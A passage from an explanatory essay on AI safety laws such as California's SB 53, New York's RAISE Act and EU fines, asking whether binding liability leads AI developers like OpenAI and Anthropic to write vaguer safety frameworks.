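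New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could settle whether the company ever assigned its tiers, a question still open after the argument over them.

Of these regulators, the European Union can impose the largest fines. The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of sales, which is comparable to the cost of a short delay.

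### Do companies promise less when promises are binding?

SB 53 gives developers a reason to be cautious about what they write, because each test a company promises is another chance to break the law. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose and only has them explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so the easiest way to comply is to publish a short, vague framework.

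Vague rules can protect a company, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows. OpenAI's rule had at least two plausible readings, and OpenAI chose the one under which it had done nothing wrong. After that dispute, a lawyer might advise another developer to leave its rules ambiguous. There is no sign that OpenAI made the rule ambiguous on purpose, since the framework dates from before SB 53 became law.

The evidence from the frameworks is mixed. Five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, the opposite of what the objection predicts, although many of their thresholds were still vague. Anthropic weakened its policy within two months of SB 53 taking effect, but it gave competition as its reason. OpenAI had added its clause about rivals months before California passed the law.

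OpenAI's two frameworks offer more direct evidence that liability did not make the company promise less. The legal one covers loss of control, which the voluntary one apparently leaves out, and has a definite three-tier scale.

OpenAI probably took the four categories in its legal document from the EU's code of practice, which lists the same four risks for developers to assess. California made it punishable for a company not to follow its own framework. Together, these rules suggest that lawmakers can prevent developers from promising too little by setting a minimum, though developers can still be vague about everything above it.

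A common minimum standard would also reduce companies' fear of losing business to less careful rivals. SB 53 does little to reduce that fear, because it holds each company to its own framework, so the most ambitious company takes on the most legal risk. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026 and backed four California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. OpenAI may sincerely want better rules, but a company that has already paid for safeguards also benefits when its competitors have to buy them.

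To test the objection properly, researchers could compare each developer's frameworks before and after the laws and count the promises that include a number, a deadline or a named decision-maker. They would also have to check whether the company kept those promises, because a more specific promise, such as OpenAI's risk tiers, is of little use if the company does not carry it out.
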